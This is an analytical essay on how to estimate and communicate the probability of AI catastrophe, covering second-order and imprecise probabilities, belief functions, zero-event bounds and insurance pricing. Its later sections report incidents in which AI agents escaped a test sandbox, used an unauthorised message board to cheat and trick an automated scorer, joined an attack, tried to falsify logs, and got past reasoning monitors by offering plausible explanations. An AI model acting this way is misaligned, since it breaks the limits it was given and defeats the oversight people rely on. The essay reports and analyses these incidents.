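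The imaginary experiment is harder to set up for AI. A reactor is roughly the same machine from one year to the next, whereas an AI catastrophe would result from one particular history of models, companies and governments. *On probability in risk analysis of natural disasters* makes a similar objection about the mountainside at Åknes in Norway, where up to 100 million cubic metres of rock could slide and threaten the tourist site of Geiranger. The paper concludes that interpreting probability as a frequency is a fallacy when there is so little data.

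A forecaster can partly meet this objection by specifying what stays the same in every imagined repetition. If every detail of the world stays the same, the outcome presumably does too, and the frequency of catastrophe is either 0% or 100%. If everything the forecaster doesn't know is allowed to vary, the frequency is the forecaster's own probability, and there is no range. A useful range comes from fixing some of the unknowns and letting the rest vary. For example, a forecaster might put the risk by 2040 at 1% if present methods of controlling AI systems keep working as the systems improve, and at 20% if they don't. The range "1% to 20%" describes doubt about those methods. Another forecaster with the same opinions might choose a different open question and publish a different range, so readers need to know which question the range refers to.

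### When the spread matters

Uncertainty about the size of a risk doesn't change the average value of a bet on a single year, as long as the average risk is the same. For example, one risk might be known to be 10% every year. Another might also be the same every year, but nobody knows whether it is 0.1% or 19.9%, and the two are equally likely. A ticket that pays $100 if a catastrophe happens this year is worth $10 under the known risk. Under the uncertain risk it is worth either 10 cents or $19.90, with equal chances, so its average value is also $10.

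The objection is correct for a single bet. Kaplan and Garrick give the general result that the probability for the next trial equals the mean of the distribution over the frequency. Someone who will face the risk for one year, and can learn nothing before deciding, needs only the mean, but over longer periods the two risks differ.

| | Known risk (10% a year) | Uncertain risk (0.1% or 19.9% a year) |
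|---|---|---|
| Chance of a catastrophe in the first year | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of at least one in two years | 19% | 18% |
| Chance of at least one in ten years | 65% | 45% |
| Estimate for the second year if the first is clean | 10% | 8.9% |
| Average wait for the first catastrophe | 10 years | about 500 years |

The ten-year figures come from the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in all ten years. With the known risk, that chance is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35%. With the uncertain risk, it is 99% if the yearly figure is 0.1% and 11% if the yearly figure is 19.9%, which averages 55%. For a given risk in the first year, more spread always makes a catastrophe less likely over a longer period. This is because a catastrophe will probably come early if the yearly risk is 19.9%, so the later years add less to the total.

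The uncertain risk is worse in another respect if the catastrophe can happen more than once. Both risks average one catastrophe per decade, but the uncertain risk is more likely to produce several in the same decade. Its chance of four or more in ten years is about 6%, compared with 1.3% for the known risk.

Converting between time spans also becomes unreliable. Spreading the 45% figure evenly over the decade gives 5.8% a year, but the chance in the first year is 10%. The average wait is even more misleading. It is about 500 years because there is an even chance that the yearly risk is 0.1%, in which case the wait averages 1,000 years. Treating the event as "once in 500 years" would put next year's risk at 0.2%, a fiftieth of the correct figure. *Some Limitations of Frequency as a Component of Risk* (2009) warns that neither the average number of events per year nor the reciprocal of the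 average wait is enough to rank two risks of equal severity.

Experience also changes the estimate for the uncertain risk, but not for the known one. A year without a catastrophe has a 99.9% chance if the yearly risk is 0.1%, and an 80.1% chance if it is 19.9%. After one such year, the weights on the two possibilities therefore shift from 50:50 to about 55:45, and the estimate falls to 8.9%. If a catastrophe happens and leaves forecasters alive, the estimate rises to 19.8%.

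Research can provide the same information without the wait. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, and a safeguard that prevents it for one year costs $12 billion. At a 10% risk, the expected loss is $10 billion, so the safeguard isn't worth buying. For the known risk, a study to measure the yearly risk would waste money. For the uncertain risk, the study has an even chance of finding the higher figure, in which case the safeguard would prevent an expected loss of $19.9 billion for $12 billion, a gain of $7.9 billion. Since the chance of that gain is one half, the study is worth up to $3.95 billion. One developer may therefore have good reason to fund research when another with the same point estimate has none.

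Spread also matters when many systems share one unknown flaw. Suppose a hundred companies each run an AI system with a 1% chance of a serious accident this year. If the accidents are independent, the chance of five or more is about 0.3%. Now suppose all the companies use the same underlying model. There is a 90% chance that it is sound and causes no accidents, and a 10% chance that a hidden flaw gives every company a 10% risk. Each company still has a 1% chance of an accident, so a regulator who saw only the individual estimates would miss that the chance of five or more has risen to almost 10%. Insurers know this pattern from market crashes, which hit every policy at once.

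### Sharp and imprecise credences

A second-order distribution always has a mean, so it implies one price for a single bet. Some philosophers think even this is too definite, and that a rational person's degree of belief, or credence, may be a range of numbers with no weights assigned to them (an imprecise credence). Others think it must be a single number (a sharp credence).

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any precise probability that the next object is toothpaste, such as 54%, seems arbitrary. The philosopher James M. Joyce, whom Elga quotes, argues that the right response to such unspecific evidence is a spread of credences rather than a precise probability, even for someone with unlimited time and computing power.

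The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares an imprecise credence to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion. It also distinguishes the balance of evidence (which way it points) from its weight (how much of it there is). Someone who has seen thousands of tosses of a fair coin and someone who knows nothing about an unfamiliar coin can both have a credence of 50% in heads, although the first has much more evidence.

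Experiments with an urn suggest that many people care about this difference. The urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think red is more likely than blue. But they would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests the opposite. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, and a second-order distribution doesn't help, because it still gives blue one average probability. People seem to avoid bets with unknown odds, though some experiments cited in the encyclopedia found the pattern less common than researchers usually assume.

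Elga objects that imprecise credences, which are ranges instead of single numbers, give no sensible guidance about what to do. Suppose a person's credence in rain tomorrow is the whole range from 10% to 80%. They know they will be offered two bets, one right after the other. The first is against rain, and wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains. The second is on rain, with the same stakes. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, so refusing both is a mistake. A person whose credence was a single number would not refuse both, because the bet against rain is attractive below 60% and the bet on rain is attractive above 40%. But with a credence of 10% to 80%, each bet looks good at one end of the range and bad at the other. If that makes both bets optional, the person may refuse both.

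A person could avoid the mistake by always betting as if the probability were the midpoint of the range, here 45%. But then a ticket that pays $100 if it rains is worth exactly $45 to them, which Elga thinks is as falsely precise as a sharp credence. They could instead let each choice narrow the range, so that refusing the bet against rain raises their credence in rain to at least 60%. That would mean they changed their mind about the weather because they refused a bet. Elga also rejects a rule that people must keep their later choices consistent with their earlier ones, because to someone who cares only about money, a bet on rain has the same consequences whether or not they have just refused a different bet.

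Several philosophers have replied. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions, and *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* argues that sharp credences have trouble representing agnosticism. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend the rule to choose the option with the best worst-case average. Under this rule, a person with a credence of 10% to 80% would pay at most $10 for the $100 rain ticket and demand at least $80 to sell one.

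Under that rule, a person who thinks ahead will accept both bets. They would refuse either bet alone, because the worst-case average is −$5 for the bet against rain and −$7.50 for the bet on rain. But adding the bet on rain after accepting the bet against rain guarantees a profit of $5. The rule has a different drawback for AI risk, because only the pessimistic end of the range counts. A regulator who followed it would treat "0.1% to 20%" as 20%, and developers would have a strong incentive to lower the top of their ranges.

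Imprecise credences can also fail to respond to evidence. Suppose a committee has two members, one certain that the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.1% and the other certain that it is 19.9%. Because neither has any reason to change their estimate, the range is still 0.1% to 19.9% after fifty years without a catastrophe. With a second-order distribution over the same two values, each such year shifts weight toward 0.1%, so the average estimate falls steadily. A defender of imprecision can make the range respond to evidence by choosing members who are unsure of the yearly risk, but then each member needs a second-order distribution.

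Ranges are also difficult to score. A forecaster whose credence is 10%, and whose penalty is the squared error, minimizes the average penalty by reporting 10%. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) draws on a theorem that no scoring rule gives the same strict incentive for honesty when probabilities are imprecise. The organisers of a forecasting tournament can pay people to report a single number honestly, but they have no equally good way to pay for an honest range without weights.

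Weights on the values inside a published range seem worth including. Elga's argument isn't a reason to publish only a point estimate, since a person with a sharp credence can still have a very wide second-order distribution. But "1% to 20%" alone doesn't determine the mean. If every value in the range is equally likely, the mean is 10.5%. If the values are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that 1% to 2% gets as much weight as 10% to 20%, the mean is 6.3%. Forecasters should publish the mean with the range if they accept either distribution, and say that the range has no weights if they accept neither.

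### One number and its resilience

Gregory Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, suggests that forecasters can publish a single number without overstating what they know if they also say how resilient it is. A forecaster whose best guess is 0.37 would give that number and add, for instance, that another hour of thought would probably move it up or down by a factor of two. The forecaster shouldn't replace it with "roughly 0.4" or "fairly unlikely", which loses information. Rounding can matter even for rough guesses. If someone rounds a 12% chance of famine to 10%, every later calculation that uses the figure starts with a probability a sixth too low.

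A forecaster's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. If a forecaster at 10% expects to end up at either 5% or 20% and thinks both equally likely, the average is 12.5%, and they should report that now. A forecast of 10% is consistent only if the move to 5% is twice as likely as the move to 20%.

Resilience partly solves the problem that nobody can observe the true chance of a catastrophe by 2040, because people can observe how a forecaster's estimate changes. For example, a developer could publish an estimate of 10% in January and give a 90% chance that its estimate a year later will be between 4% and 20%. Readers could check that range the following January. If the developer's estimates repeatedly moved further than it had expected, its ranges would be too narrow.

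The check has limits because an estimate can be stable if the evidence is strong or if the forecaster is stubborn, and a developer could avoid changing its number to look reliable. The range also depends on what further thought or evidence the forecaster has in mind. An hour of thought might move an estimate by one percentage point, while a decade of experience with more capable systems might move it by thirty.

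### Belief and Plausibility

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre, argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) that probability is a poor way to express what experts know about AI catastrophe. "P(doom)" is a popular nickname for the probability of such a catastrophe. Lohn accepts that distributions improve on point estimates, but he objects that analysts who use them must assume a structure, such as a bell curve, that the evidence rarely justifies.

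He illustrates the alternative with a six-sided die of which a player has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. A third of the visible sides have a star, so 1/3 is a reasonable probability of rolling one. The player has seen a star on only one of the six sides, so the *Belief* in a star is 1/6. Two sides are certainly blank and the other four could all have stars, so the *Plausibility* of a star is 4/6. Belief measures the evidence for an outcome, Plausibility is one minus the evidence against it, and the gap between them represents ignorance.

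The die's hidden sides could have anywhere from zero to three stars, so the true frequency of stars is 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6. Kaplan and Garrick's method requires a weight for each frequency, which produces a second-order distribution. Equal weights give a mean of 42%. Lohn's method gives the two ends of the range without weighting the values between them. He warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always limits on a probability, especially after an analyst has combined the views of experts who disagree.

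Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: the certainty that a catastrophe will happen, the certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. To get a probability, he divides the certainty for an outcome by the total certainty for and against it, leaving ignorance out. Very different views can then produce the same probability:

| Certain of catastrophe | Certain of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
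|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.25 | 0.997 |

An expert with the view in the top row claims to understand the risk fully, while one with the view in the bottom row has almost no evidence either way. Lohn also shows that the 250-fold gap between concerned and sceptical forecasters is mathematically compatible with equal Belief in catastrophe, if the sceptics see much more evidence against it.

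Some people do appear to mix up these quantities. In the forum post *Are we misreporting p(doom)s?*, the writer gives a p(doom) of 50% but says that every scenario they can imagine ends badly. The other 50% allows for things they haven't considered. In Lohn's terms, that is a Belief of 0.5 and a Plausibility of 1, which is different from thinking that half of all possible futures turn out well.

The bottom row of the table shows that the expert knows very little, but a policymaker deciding how much to spend on safeguards must still turn it into something like a probability, and the result depends heavily on the method. Lohn's formula gives 0.25, using only 0.4% of the total and leaving out the rest, which represents ignorance. Splitting that ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe would give about 0.5 instead.

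### Combining experts who disagree

Lohn's proposal uses the mathematics of Dempster–Shafer theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. *Introduction to belief functions* (Pichon, 2025) lists reliability, medicine and climate change among the fields where people now use it. One attraction is its explicit methods for combining conflicting evidence.

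Suppose one expert puts 15% of their certainty on catastrophe and 85% on no catastrophe, while another puts 20% and 80%. Multiplying their certainties gives 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 for agreement on no catastrophe. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, where one expert's evidence for catastrophe contradicts the other's evidence against it. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, which gives a Belief of 0.03 ÷ 0.71, or about 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 0.03 but raises Plausibility to 0.32.

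The results change again if the experts' remaining 85% and 80% are ignorance, or if the analyst treats each expert as only 30% reliable. Lohn works through these cases:

| What the analyst assumes | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remainder is ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| The remainder is evidence against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| The remainder is evidence against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
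| As above, but experts are 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| As above, but experts are 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

The same two opening statements, "15%" and "20%", can lead to a Belief anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32. The result here depends more on what the experts meant by the remainder than on the choice of rule, which supports Lohn's case for asking them. Both rules also assume the experts provide independent evidence. Dempster's rule gives 0.042, which is lower than either expert's figure, because it counts their doubts as two separate reasons to expect no catastrophe. AI experts have mostly read the same papers, and for such cases Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which resembles an average. With both experts at 30% reliability, logarithmic pooling gives a Belief of 0.052.

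Lohn calls the variety of rules and results an important shortcoming, and cites Zadeh's *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986) on paradoxical outcomes. In a well-known example, one doctor is 99% certain that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. Another is 99% certain that the patient has concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. A tumour is the only diagnosis that both consider possible, so Dempster's rule makes it certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

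Lohn also concedes that experts may be no better at judging the strength of evidence than at judging probabilities, and may be worse, because analysts have had more practice with probabilities. But a witness's reliability is sometimes easier to judge than the truth of the testimony. He hopes there will never be enough catastrophes to settle the question, and says his main aim is clearer communication rather than accuracy.

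In *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl found difficulties with the theory of belief functions in all three tasks he examined: representing incomplete knowledge, updating beliefs and pooling evidence. If-then statements caused particular trouble because the usual way of encoding them led to counterintuitive conclusions. Shafer, in his *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, called Pearl's review of the problems thorough. Pearl still saw some value in the theory, and Lohn quotes his view that it offers "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered".

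In *Re: Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions*, Pearl (1999) later interpreted Belief as the probability that the evidence proves a statement, which he said had settled his own difficulties with it. In the die example, the player can be sure of a star only if the one visible star comes up, which has a probability of 1/6. This interpretation makes Belief easier to understand but narrows its use. A government deciding whether to restrict a model wants to know how likely a catastrophe is, and it would be unwise to wait for proof.

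Henry Kyburg's *Bayesian and Non-Bayesian Evidential Updating* shows that sets of ordinary probabilities can represent everything the Dempster–Shafer method can. It also shows that updating on uncertain evidence with the Dempster–Shafer method produces ranges that lie within those from ordinary probability theory and may be narrower. A narrower range is a problem for anyone who adopts the method to avoid overstating what they know.

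Lohn's recommendation doesn't depend on the disputed mathematics. He wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. Asking about the evidence against a catastrophe would distinguish a developer that has tested its safeguards for years from one that has found no evidence either way, even if both rate the risk as "low".

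## What can be inferred when no catastrophe has been recorded

The plainest evidence against an AI catastrophe is that none has happened. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so by the end of 2026 the world has had about four years of capable, widely used AI systems without a catastrophe. Four years is a short record, and it rules out little.

### The bound from an empty record

Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe is the same every year, p, and that one year doesn't affect the next. The chance of n clean years in a row is then (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually ask how large p could be before such a record would have a chance of only 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

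p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After four years without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the yearly risk is about 53%, since 1 − 0.05^(1/4) = 0.527. If the yearly risk were higher than that, the chance of a catastrophe within four years would have been more than 95%. A yearly risk of 10% is far from ruled out, because it would produce four years without a catastrophe about two times in three.

When n is large, the formula is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Doctors call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for records of more than 30 patients, as a reminder that a complication they have never seen may still be fairly common. By the same rule, showing that the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years without one.

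A clean record can be weak evidence even with far more trials. In medicine, an old contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue visible on a scan, caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors then gave a new agent to 167 patients, and none reacted. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the new agent's risk is 1.8%, twelve times the risk of the old agent.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism in the rule of three compounds when analysts combine several probabilities. Suppose a developer tracks four separate threats and has 100 clean years for each. Each threat gets a bound of about 3% a year, and adding them gives 12%. But the developer also has 100 years without any of the four, so the bound on the total is still about 3%.

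### What the prior contributes

The 53% bound doesn't mean that the yearly risk has a 95% chance of being below 53%, because the bound is calculated without a prior. A prior is a probability distribution over the possible values of the risk from before the record began. Bayes' rule combines it with the record to give how likely those values are now.

The usual prior for a yearly risk is a Beta distribution, whose two parameters, *a* and *b*, work roughly as if the analyst had already seen *a* catastrophes and *b* clean years. After *n* more clean years, *b* becomes *b* + *n*, and the mean estimate is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b* + *n*). The table compares the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats every yearly risk from 0% to 100% as equally likely, with the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), a standard choice for people who want to assume little. The last row shows a prior a sceptic might choose, Beta(0.01,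 1).

| Prior | Mean before any data | Mean after 4 clean years | 95th percentile after 4 clean years | Mean after 100 clean years | Mean if a catastrophe follows the 4 clean years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 17% | 45% | 1.0% | 29% |
| Jeffreys | 50% | 10% | 36% | 0.5% | 25% |
| Sceptic's | 1% | 0.2% | 0.07% | 0.01% | 17% |

The same four years without a catastrophe lead to estimates of 17% and 0.2%, an eightyfold difference that comes entirely from the priors. More such years lower all the estimates but never bring them proportionally closer. After a century without a catastrophe, the uniform prior still gives about a hundred times the sceptic's figure. A single catastrophe, however, would bring the two estimates within a factor of two.

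None of these priors is very believable. The uniform and Jeffreys priors start with an even chance that the yearly risk is above 50%, which almost nobody believed in 2022. The sceptic's prior puts half its weight on yearly risks below about 1 in 10^30. After four years without a catastrophe, it gives a mean of 0.2% but a 95th percentile of only 0.07%, so a standard 90% range would exclude the mean. Nearly all of the expected risk comes from a small chance that the yearly risk is far higher than the sceptic believes.

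Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that no prior is neutral when the count is zero, so analysts should use what they know. For the contrast agent, they centred the prior on the old agent's risk of 0.15% and gave a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was below 0.75%. After 167 patients with no events, the mean fell to 0.022% and the 95th percentile to 0.11%, far below the rule of three's upper limit of 1.8%. This result is sensible if the new agent resembles the old one, but AI has no predecessor with a measured risk on which to base a prior.

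They also warn against using deliberately cautious inputs. One of them had a newborn daughter, Casey, who tested positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 babies had tested negative. Using the upper bound for the test's false-positive rate put Casey's chance of having the disorder at about 2%, because a high rate makes a positive result look like an error. Using the mean of a carefully chosen distribution gave about 5%. A developer could make the same mistake by assuming that its monitoring produces many false alarms and then dismissing a real alarm.

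A developer that estimates a range for catastrophe risk from a record with no catastrophes should therefore publish its prior alongside the range and explain why it chose that prior. Readers who disagree with the prior can then recalculate the range using their own.

### Changing risks and missing observers

The calculations so far assume that the risk is the same every year. That assumption is too optimistic for AI, because each model differs from the last, models become more capable, and people give them more to do.

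If the expected number of catastrophes per year doubles annually, four clean years (years without a catastrophe) exclude only a risk above 96% for the fifth. Waiting longer doesn't help, because each year's expected number exceeds the total for all earlier years, so the bound never falls below 95%. With growth of 10% a year, even an endless clean record provides only as much evidence as ten clean years at next year's level of risk, which gives a bound of 26%. If safeguards improve faster than capabilities grow, the risk falls and the record is more informative than it looks. But we can't tell from the record alone whether the risk is rising or falling.

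Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to have dangerous goals, partly because Opus 4.5, a similar model, had shown no warning signs in wide use. It acknowledged that this argument would not cover all future models, since it depends on experience with a close predecessor. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR doubted that even these two models were similar enough. Using private information about the changes in scale and training, it concluded that Opus 4.5's behaviour could not provide strong assurance about Opus 4.6. It asked for evidence that similar changes had left earlier models' behaviour intact.

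A further difficulty applies only to extinction, because nobody would survive to observe it. Anyone who examines the record will therefore find no extinction in it, however high the risk was. Some people conclude that survival so far provides no evidence about the risk of extinction.

Years without an extinction seem to be some evidence that the risk is low. The chance of surviving four years is 99.6% if the yearly extinction risk is 0.1%, and about 6% if it is 50%, so by ordinary reasoning survival favours the lower risk by 16 to 1. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad because all fifty marksmen miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. Philosophers haven't agreed on when survivors can reason this way, so a careful analyst could give extinction-free years less weight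 than ordinary reasoning would. This problem is much smaller for most of the threats in developers' risk reports, such as an attack with a biological weapon, because they would probably leave many people alive to record them.

### Uneventful deployment and the chance of noticing trouble

Developers have another kind of clean record when millions of people use a model for months and nobody reports anything alarming. This record supplies far more trials than a count of years. Anthropic (2025) left most evidence of this kind out of its pilot report on sabotage so that the analysis could also apply to later models. By 2026, Anthropic was using such evidence as one of several reasons for a "very low" rating, and METR's agreement also depended on it.

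The absence of a recorded catastrophe is evidence of safety only if somebody would have noticed a dangerous model. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has dangerous goals, and thinks there is a 90% chance that someone would have noticed such a model by now. After an uneventful period, the suspicion falls to 1.1%. If the chance of noticing is 50%, the suspicion falls only to 5.3%, and if the chance is 10%, only to 9.1%. So a risk report that cites uneventful use needs a range for the chance of detection.

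The chance of seeing misbehaviour depends on how often it occurs. METR recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, from 10% of use to nearly all of it. If a model misbehaves 20 times and monitors see a random tenth of its work, there's an 88% chance they see at least one case. If it misbehaves once, the chance is 10%. Staff might notice by other means, but uneventful use is better evidence against common faults than against rare ones, and a single case might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

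Anthropic conceded in February that a model with consistent bad aims could do nothing suspicious for months to avoid being caught. The company thought this very unlikely to arise without earlier, clumsier failures that would have alerted staff.

Events later in the year suggest that Anthropic was less likely to notice warning signs than its staff believed. In July, Anthropic searched its old cybersecurity tests and found the three break-ins mentioned earlier. In a letter, Office of Rep. Casar (2026) asked whether those were the only ones. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic (2026) described a fourth, which its first search had missed and which staff found in August while assembling files for METR. It dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model under review in February when Anthropic wrote that it had seen no significant warning signs in its earlier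 models. Nobody knew at the time that this version had attacked a real target. The incident doesn't refute the February argument, because that argument concerned models in public use and this was an internal test.

The worst of the four incidents involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded malicious software to a public repository while reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later ran its new monitors of model reasoning on the transcript, and they missed the incident because they also accepted the model's explanations. Danger and detection aren't independent here, so a calculation that treats them as independent will overstate how reassuring a clean record is.

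### Whether there is any basis for a number

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

Induction estimates a risk from past cases. A car insurer looks at similar drivers, and its estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it counts as similar. Forecasters have tried comparing AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these comparisons shows whether people can build superintelligent AI or could lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties. Deduction estimates a risk from a trusted theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a civilisation-ending asteroid because they have seen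 thousands of small impacts and understand how frequency falls with size, but nobody has comparable equations for technology and government. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%.

They also argue that a good track record is not enough reason to trust personal judgement. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. On their assumptions, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show which is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. Exaggerated estimates of rare events would therefore go undetected.

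This part of the case is overstated. The figure of a hundred million questions assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in which questions each one gets far outweighs the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand would be enough. The zero-event bound also applies to forecasters. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and those figures are right, there is only a 5% chance that none of the events happens. However, skill at forecasting other rare events may not carry over to AI, and asking more questions about earthquakes or coups can't resolve that objection.

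Narayanan and Kapoor direct their argument at governments, which owe citizens a justification for burdensome restrictions. They accept that forecasts may help companies make private decisions, and they ask forecasters who publish to explain their evidence and method. They want governments to choose policies that do some good across a range of possible risk levels, including negligible ones, rather than act on the forecasts.

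A reader replied beneath the essay that uncertainty also weakens the case against restricting AI development. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to support the essay's claim that restrictions would probably increase it, and a robust policy should also work if the risk turns out to be high. I think an unknown probability gives no more support to leaving development alone than to restricting it.

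Asteroid risk has a natural baseline, which is the chance of disaster if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid. Another reader pointed out that AI risk has no such baseline, because making a system controllable is part of making it useful. Anyone who publishes an estimate should therefore state which safeguards and policies it assumes.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer reach the opposite conclusion about numbers in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligent AI as likely to end in disaster. They want developers to quantify their uncertainty, even if the figure is a guess, and to include the chance that tests miss a dangerous ability. They argue that developers already act as if the risk were acceptable, and that publishing a figure would let others criticise that belief. A wide range published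 with its reasoning would partly address their concern that omitting a number hides speculation, as well as Narayanan and Kapoor's concern that a number makes speculation look like knowledge. It wouldn't give governments the firm basis that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for.

### Near misses as data

Astronomers make up for the lack of recorded large impacts by counting small ones. Smaller AI incidents can now be counted too, and the best documented is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, on cybersecurity exercises. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw.

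METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 transcripts. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They seldom seemed to want to deceive people. The investigation covered only one week, although agents had been using such message boards since May.

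It isn't clear how many events to count here. The seven hundred agents that took part shared methods and a message board, so an insurer would probably treat this as one event with many claims. The number of trials is just as unclear. In its July disclosure, Anthropic reported break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. After the fourth incident, it widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Seven runs out of 481 million is about 1 in 69 million, but most of those transcripts probably offered no comparable opportunity.

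Counts also depend on who looks and what they call an incident. The OECD's monitor separates incidents, where AI has caused harm, from hazards, where it plausibly could. Its machine-written entry, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), classes Anthropic's August report as a hazard because no harm has occurred, yet its summary mentions the cyber incidents. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wanted developers to log them systematically. Without such logs, a rise in the count may only mean that more people are looking. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that disclosures by two companies within nine days don't establish an industry pattern.

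Better counts would still leave a long extrapolation. Suppose there are 100 AI incidents a year that each cost at least $1 million, and that each tenfold increase in cost makes incidents rarer by a constant factor. If that factor is about 10, a hundred incidents would typically pin it down only to between 6.3 and 16. The consequences for larger losses are:

| Factor by which a tenfold larger loss is rarer | Average gap between losses above $1 billion | Average gap between losses above $1 trillion |
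|---|---|---|
| 6.3 | 2.5 years | 630 years |
| 10 | 10 years | 10,000 years |
| 16 | 40 years | 160,000 years |

At a billion dollars the answers differ by a factor of 16, and at a trillion by about 250. Both figures assume that the same pattern continues as losses grow. But large and small accidents can have different causes, whereas a large asteroid is the same kind of object as a small one. BP had taken falling rates of personal injury at its American refineries as a sign of safety, though injuries from slips and falls had little to do with the pressure in a distillation tower. In 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers.

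The AI incidents share some, but not all, of the causes of the feared catastrophes. In Anthropic's four cases, a single model pursued the exercise it had been given and didn't hide its actions. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents coordinated and some tried to falsify their logs, but mostly to score well. Nobody can work out the yearly chance of losing control of AI from these events. They are more useful for judging the separate steps that such a catastrophe would need. Forecasters no longer have to treat one of those steps, agents cooperating without permission, as hypothetical. The petroleum industry uses near misses in a similar way. According to Collman and colleagues, its investigators try to document risks that the organisation hadn't expected, so that somebody must deal with them.

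Researchers can also rerun AI incidents, which they cannot do with refinery fires. One of Anthropic's models stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack, so the original outcome may have been luck. In a reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The overall rate of break-ins was low because the circumstances were rare, not because the models behaved well in them. These frequencies are uncertain too, since the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

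### How insurers price terrorism and cyberattacks

Insurers sell cover against some dangers that have very little loss history. Before the September 11 attacks in 2001, most American commercial policies included terrorism at no separate charge. The attacks cost insurers more than $30 billion, and many reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, then stopped covering terrorism. Congress responded in 2002 with a federal backstop. Its 2019 renewal has the government pay 80% of an insurer's losses above a deductible after a sufficiently large attack, and caps total cover at $100 billion a year.

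Insurers still have to price their own share. They ask experts how likely various attacks are and use engineering models to estimate the damage from each, as catastrophe modellers also do for storms. They trust the damage estimates more than the frequencies because the physics of a truck bomb is better understood than terrorists' plans. Many therefore limit how much property they insure within a few hundred metres of a likely target, which caps the loss from one bomb whatever its probability.

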